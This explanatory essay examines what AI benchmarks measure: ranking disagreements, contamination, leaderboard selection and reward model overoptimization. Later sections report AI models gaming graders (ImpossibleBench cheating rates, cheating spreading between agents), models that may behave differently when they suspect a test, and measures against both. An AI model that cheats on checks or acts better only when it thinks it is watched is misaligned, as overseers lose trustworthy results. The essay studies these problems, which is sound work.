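If benchmarks have construct validity, those for the same ability should rank models similarly, and more similarly than those for different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing 53 models' results on 48 benchmarks, after excluding eight that barely separated the models or whose results depended heavily on answer format. Knowledge benchmarks correlated with reasoning benchmarks about as strongly as they did with one another, so the scores gave little reason to treat knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities.

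By contrast, safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often correlated weakly, and some correlations were near or below zero. Across three of these concepts, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Desai and colleagues do not take weak correlations as proof that the tests are bad, because a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts. But a developer who reports one bias score cannot assume that another bias test would give a similar result.

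One of their examples shows how a safety score can measure something other than safety. In a question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, so an improvement in reasoning could look like a reduction in bias. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

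Noise does not explain all such disagreements. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Eight of the tests had a split-half reliability of at least 0.8, yet the average correlation between their rankings was 0.25. Refusals lowered the agreement by about a quarter, because the tests scored them as zero. A model that refuses to manipulate people therefore looks unpersuasive, although it may be very persuasive when it complies.

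*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case that resembles the six invented models. One component accounted for 95% of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. But in two pairs of tasks with nearly the same content, the Kendall correlations between rankings were only 0.29 and 0.24, mostly because the scoring rules differed. For example, one task gave partial credit and its counterpart did not. Technical settings also had large effects. One benchmark ended each answer at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it had answered, and correcting this raised its score by 85.9 points. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark.

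### Repeating the same test

Researchers can also check whether repeating a test gives the same ranking, much as split-half reliability checks did for fuzzers. Large leads usually persist. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark for materials research, redrew its problems at random 10,000 times and compared five general-purpose models. GPT-6 Astra came first in 97% of the draws.

A small lead on a benchmark often doesn't predict a lead on other tests or in use. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, ran ten models five times each on 28 tasks. One model's number of passes varied by as many as three between runs, so the benchmark cannot reliably separate models that are one or two passes apart. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) found that rankings based on a single version of a set of maths problems were unstable. Four of the top ten models still changed places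 when the number of versions rose from three to five, but the rankings changed little between five and ten.

Even a very large sample may not reliably identify the leader when models are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to change the leader on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. With the runner-up excluded from the data, changing the leader required removing 38 votes. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared the safety rankings of 13 models under different benchmarks and scoring methods. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but one mid-ranked finance model ranged over nine positions.

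### How much of an ability the tasks sample

A benchmark can give repeatable rankings and still leave out most of the ability it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and that figure is generous because a paper could qualify by suggesting that its design better captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

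Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1% chose any of their tasks at random from a defined set. Taking tasks from a convenient source can subtly distort the sample. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that students take without calculators. The exam writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score does not show that a model can handle large numbers.

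Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with a US government database of occupations. Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of the database's 23 job families. Benchmarks with more tasks did not necessarily cover more job families. WebShop covered two with 12,251 shopping tasks, while GDPval covered 11 with 220 tasks. They estimated that 88% of management work is digital, but management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples they analysed. Most examples came from computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of American workers.

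This kind of coverage has the same weakness as code coverage, because a job family counts as covered even if only one task falls within it. SWE-bench covers only three families, which is reasonable for a test of software repair but a problem when someone treats its score as evidence about office work in general.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). Of these, 170 tested only for known risks with triggers fixed in advance, such as a set list of harmful requests. Another 33 tested for new forms of known risks, and only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Most (166) relied mainly on pass or fail rates, and only 36 distinguished harms by severity.

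Pass rates also don't account for how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones, so its failure rate was about three times as high for sexual requests, which were also about 42 times as common. Per 100,000 queries, the formula gives about seven failures for hateful requests and 900 for sexual ones. (The paper prints the equivalent of 120 for sexual requests, which doesn't match its own inputs.) The calculation assumes that users' requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's, which may not be true.

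### From a score to working software

A higher coding score is useful to a company only if developers find the model's output worth using and finish their work sooner. The code they produce also has to be reliable, and the company has to release more or better software that people use. Most studies test just one or two of these conditions.

*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a benchmark's ranking of AI tools matches a ranking based on whether developers use their output. The tools comment on proposed code changes, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell such tools. For the fixed test, experts listed 136 problems in 50 code changes, and a tool's precision was the share of its comments that matched a listed problem. On GitHub, an AI judge examined hundreds of thousands of changes to see whether developers had acted on the tools' comments,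 and precision was the share of comments that matched a developer's later action. The two precision rankings of 11 tools had a correlation of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.94).

The rankings did not match on F1, which also counts the problems a tool missed. Developers sometimes postpone a valid fix, and the experts' list was incomplete, so the two methods count different things as missed. The fixed test was therefore a fair guide to which tools make useful comments, but not to which tool is best overall.

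METR's 2025 trial tested whether having AI helps developers finish work sooner. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and the trial randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports a 20% slowdown with AI, using data from February to June 2025.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. From this trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR nevertheless thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, and that the gain could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the trial, because the people who gain most from AI may be unwilling to work without it. Neither trial compared models with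 different benchmark scores, so the results do not show how much time a ten-point increase in benchmark score would save.

Asking developers how much they gained is easier, but less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results can be right, because the trial had different participants and measured speed rather than value, but METR gives other reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

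*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double. At the level of AI use in April 2026, changes that undid earlier work rose 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, so the share of work that developers later reversed did not rise.

That is encouraging, but people usually reverse a change only after somebody notices a serious problem. Code that works but is hard to maintain could stay in place for years. The load per reviewer at the company also roughly doubled, automated review replaced some human review, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. He and his colleagues warn that the share of changes accepted is weak evidence of quality when review has become more lenient or automated.

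More code does not necessarily lead to a proportional rise in releases, because coding is only part of the work of a release. If coding takes 30% of the time, tripling coding speed shortens the whole job by 20%, allowing 25% more releases.

### When a model suspects a test

Safety tests raise a further problem, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. This matters less for tests of ability, since a model that proves a difficult theorem during a test has shown that it can prove it. A safety test uses good behaviour in one setting as evidence of good behaviour in another, and that evidence is weak if the model might act differently when it detects no signs of a test.

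Suppose a model behaves safely in all of 1,000 test runs. If those runs represent ordinary use, its rate of unsafe behaviour is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of them, only 40 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion, and the upper limit rises to about 7%. Even that limit may be too low, because the 40 runs are not a random sample and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

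A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not prove that it behaved better because of it. The model may consider the possibility without believing it, and a model that suspects a test just as often during ordinary work might behave the same way in both settings. To find out whether suspicion changes behaviour in tests compared with real use, researchers would need to know how often it arises in real use, and to compare the model's behaviour in otherwise identical situations with and without signs of a test.

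## Benchmark scores as targets for AI developers and models

AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers and investors compare them, so developers have good reason to raise the scores. They can do this by choosing which data to train on and which results to publish. Training can also unintentionally push a model towards answers that a flawed scoring network rewards. And a model working on a task may find a way to pass the grading without doing the work.

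### Training on the test

Contamination is often accidental. Developers train on text from the web, where people post benchmark problems and their solutions. Developers commonly filter out training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but this filter can miss paraphrases.

Training on tasks similar to a benchmark's is harder to object to, because a model trained on thousands of school maths problems does get better at school maths. But its score is then a weaker guide to its other abilities, and a model without that training looks worse than it is. That would explain why two sets of maths problems ranked models more similarly once every model had trained on such problems.

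Researchers can measure how far a score depends on familiar problems by writing new ones of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8k, a popular set of maths problems from 2021, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8k. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Others solved slightly more of the new problems than the old in 15 minutes, so GSM1k was probably no harder.

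Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. A score of 70% on 1,205 problems has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, so a small drop for one model could easily be chance, but the same drop across a whole family is harder to attribute to chance.

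A small drop does not show that a model's training data was clean. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the benchmark and can solve a share *A* of new problems. Its benchmark score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*A*, so the drop on new problems is

*m*(1 − *A*).

If a model has memorised 20% of the answers, its score drops by 10 points on new problems when it can solve half of them, but by only one point when it can solve 95%. Zhang and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation for the leading models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop, and they doubt that the company filtered the training data for that model alone.

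Memorisation probably explains part of the drop in the weaker models. The more probability a model assigned to the exact text of GSM8k, the more its score tended to fall on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.6. But developers who try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best GSM8k score should also expect a drop, even without a leak. The affected models had not merely memorised answers. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

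These results are from 2024, but contamination has continued. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in 2026 partly because every frontier model tested showed signs of it. Newer benchmarks such as FrontierCode keep their tasks private from the start. This prevents most leaks, but without a public version to compare with the private one, outsiders cannot measure a drop in scores between the two. Agents with internet access can also find solutions online during the test, even if the benchmark was kept out of their training data. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination.

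### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that opened in 2023, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their own question and asks which is better. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model with a lead of *d* points should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of its votes against the other model, or 64% for a lead of 100 points and 51% for a lead of 10.

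In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from two million of these contests and found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models under aliases, without having to publish the scores. They counted 27 such versions that Meta tested in early 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

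*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports entering the same model twice under different names to see what this practice could gain. The model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. The operators' reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, correctly points out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only the better result still benefits from that noise.

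Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree most about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the simulation used scores drawn from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, and says its own analysis gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

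If the versions are equally good, a rough calculation supports the operators. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would score about two standard errors, or 13 points, too high, which is equivalent to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%. This advantage shrinks as new votes come in.

The gain can be much larger if the versions really differ. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that this is no problem, because benchmarks are partly meant to help companies find their best models. That would be right if the benchmark were meant to measure how well models win votes. But Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the operators said that the version entered was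 "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made that clearer.

Companies with models in Arena also receive users' questions and can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena's operators reply that ArenaHard is a separate test, in which an AI judges answers to 500 fixed questions. ArenaHard scores correlate closely with those on the Arena leaderboard, but the correlation may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data.

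If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, the operators promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. This helps correct for luck, but not for versions tuned to please voters. Willison also objects that unpublished scores hide how well companies build useful models. Publishing every score, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would answer that objection.

### When a reward model is pushed too far

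Developers who ignore leaderboards still optimise a proxy if they train a language model against a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as that optimisation gets stronger.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting human ratings at every stage would have cost too much. This model's rating of an answer, the gold score, was treated as the answer's true quality. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. A language model was then optimised against each of the smaller reward models, and the gold score was tracked.

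They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher. With both methods, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising.

Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from those the language model originally gave. The gain in gold score was close to

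*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here *α* reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and *β* how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1).

In best-of-*n* sampling, *d*² is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the distance grows very slowly with the number of answers. With invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*, the formula gives these results:

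| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is better than taking the first one, but worse than choosing from 10. In the real experiment, the researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

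Larger reward models and more labelled data raised the gold score and reduced its later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from the original model. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping early.

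The mildest type of Goodhart's law cannot fully explain the decline, because quality would keep rising if the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality. But the experiment compares one network's ratings with another's, and people's ratings might diverge from the small model's earlier or later than the gold score did.

Some developers now train models directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

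In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the amount of rating data to the theory. They derived an upper limit on performance and proved that some method can reach it. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. This makes the decline easier to predict, but a developer still needs some independent ratings to know when performance has peaked, because the score used in training keeps rising.

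### Models that get past the grader

Reward hacking means scoring well on a grading rule without doing the task the rule was meant to check. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured it in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written description. For the shop's discount, the description might specify 10% off an order of 100, while a test passes only if the price is 95. They told models to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong, so a model that follows the instructions should score zero.

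GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong expected value. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

These rates probably overstate cheating in everyday work, because the altered tasks could not be passed honestly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so rates can differ greatly between models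 from one company. With only 25 scenarios, a difference of a few points may not carry over to other tasks, but one of 60 points is unlikely to be chance.

Cheating rates also varied widely in other tests. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the lowest rate among 13 frontier models was 0%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one benchmark. MIRI is a research institute that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, and its survey collects cases of cheating, so it doesn't show how common cheating is.

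The rates also depend on what researchers count and how they look for it. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted any attempt to go outside the permitted scope or break an explicit rule. The Decoder reported that every frontier model AISI tested tried to cheat. AISI used an automated monitor to find these attempts and treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

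Large differences in how often models cheat can reverse their ranking. Suppose one model solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks and passes 5% of the rest by cheating, while another solves 50% and passes half of the rest by cheating. The first scores 62% and the second 75%. Readers cannot tell from the scores alone whether models cheat at similar rates.

### Effects on other behaviour

If a model sometimes cheats during reinforcement learning and the grader accepts the result, training strengthens the cheating along with the useful skills. The safety risk depends on whether the model learns a trick that works on one kind of task or a more general tendency to cheat.

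Some evidence suggests that models that learn to cheat in one setting tend to misbehave in others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 varied tasks to test whether training a model on cheating that does little harm leads it to cheat where the stakes are higher. According to the paper's title, it does. This kind of training shows a model examples to imitate, so the effect could differ when a model discovers cheating for itself. An Anthropic study from August 2026 is closer to that case, and found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

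Cheating can also spread without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents, based on six frontier models, could see one another's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Agents also often copied cheats labelled as rejected. Developers who catch a cheat should therefore hide it from other agents, as labelling it as rejected may not be enough.

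A model trained with a flawed grader will not necessarily become dangerous. Some recent models cheat at low rates, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating, though a low rate on one set of scenarios does not show how a model behaves in others.

### Which countermeasures work

New or private tasks are the best remedy for memorised answers, but they take a lot of work to write. Annotators for GSM1k wrote 2,108 problems to get 1,205 usable ones. Testing a company's model also usually means sending the company the questions, so Zhang and colleagues kept some in reserve. Keeping tasks private doesn't fix a weak grader, and it makes the weakness harder for outsiders to find.

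Hiding the tests from the model reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench* to almost zero, although models then did worse on the original tasks. The drop in cheating is partly a result of the design, because a model can hardly match a wrong expected value it has never seen. Hidden tests can still accept bad work, as SWE-bench's did. Adding more hidden tests doesn't always help much in detecting cheating, either. In *EvilGenie* (2025), an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests brought only a minimal improvement.

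AI judges are worse at catching cheating on complicated tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

Stricter instructions and a way to give up can greatly reduce cheating, though not for every model. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting a model stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These measures are easy to adopt, but a benchmark with strict instructions may underestimate how often models cheat when users write looser ones.

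Using several measures helps only if they have different weaknesses. The model trained on Arena data scored much higher on ArenaHard but not on most other tasks, so a second benchmark would have shown that the gain was narrow. In machine translation, by contrast, the automatic metrics often made the same mistakes. Developers can also train for all the well-known benchmarks at once, so at least one of the measures should be new to them.

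Human review of a small sample is often enough to reveal a serious problem. If 20% of a benchmark's passes are false, a random sample of 14 passes has a 96% chance of including at least one false pass. Estimating the rate takes a larger sample, since even 100 passes would leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. If only 1% of passes are false, reviewers need to check about 300 passes to have a 95% chance of seeing a false one, and they still have to recognise it. In its own study, NIST used an AI tool to search the records of agent tests and had people confirm each case of successful cheating.

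### When passing the check is the goal

Optimising for a target can also bring real progress. The Phi and Mistral models' benchmark scores overstated their maths ability, but the models could still solve many new problems. In the reward model experiments, the gold score rose considerably before it fell. If developers had refused to optimise any imperfect measure, they would have missed these gains.

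Optimisation is safest when passing the check is itself the goal. In a computer-checked proof, a program such as Lean verifies every step, so a proof that passes establishes the theorem as stated. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. A proof that passes is valid regardless of how many failed attempts came first or whether anyone chose the problem for publicity. By contrast, the essay that a reward model scores highest out of a million might well be bad.

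Mathematicians may want more than true theorems. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them. The signatories fear that producing proofs faster and faster could damage that process.

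This is an example of causal Goodhart. Solutions used to come with understanding because people generally had to develop new ideas to find them, but an AI system can now supply a solution without anyone doing that work. The declaration offers an argument but no measurements, so it doesn't establish how often solutions come without understanding. Mathematicians may still learn a great deal by studying a machine's proof.

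Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, so formally verified machine proofs expand what they can build on. In the other response, the researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish. On that view, mathematics had already turned a proxy, the number of papers, into a target before AI companies arrived, and slowing the companies down would not fix how departments hire.
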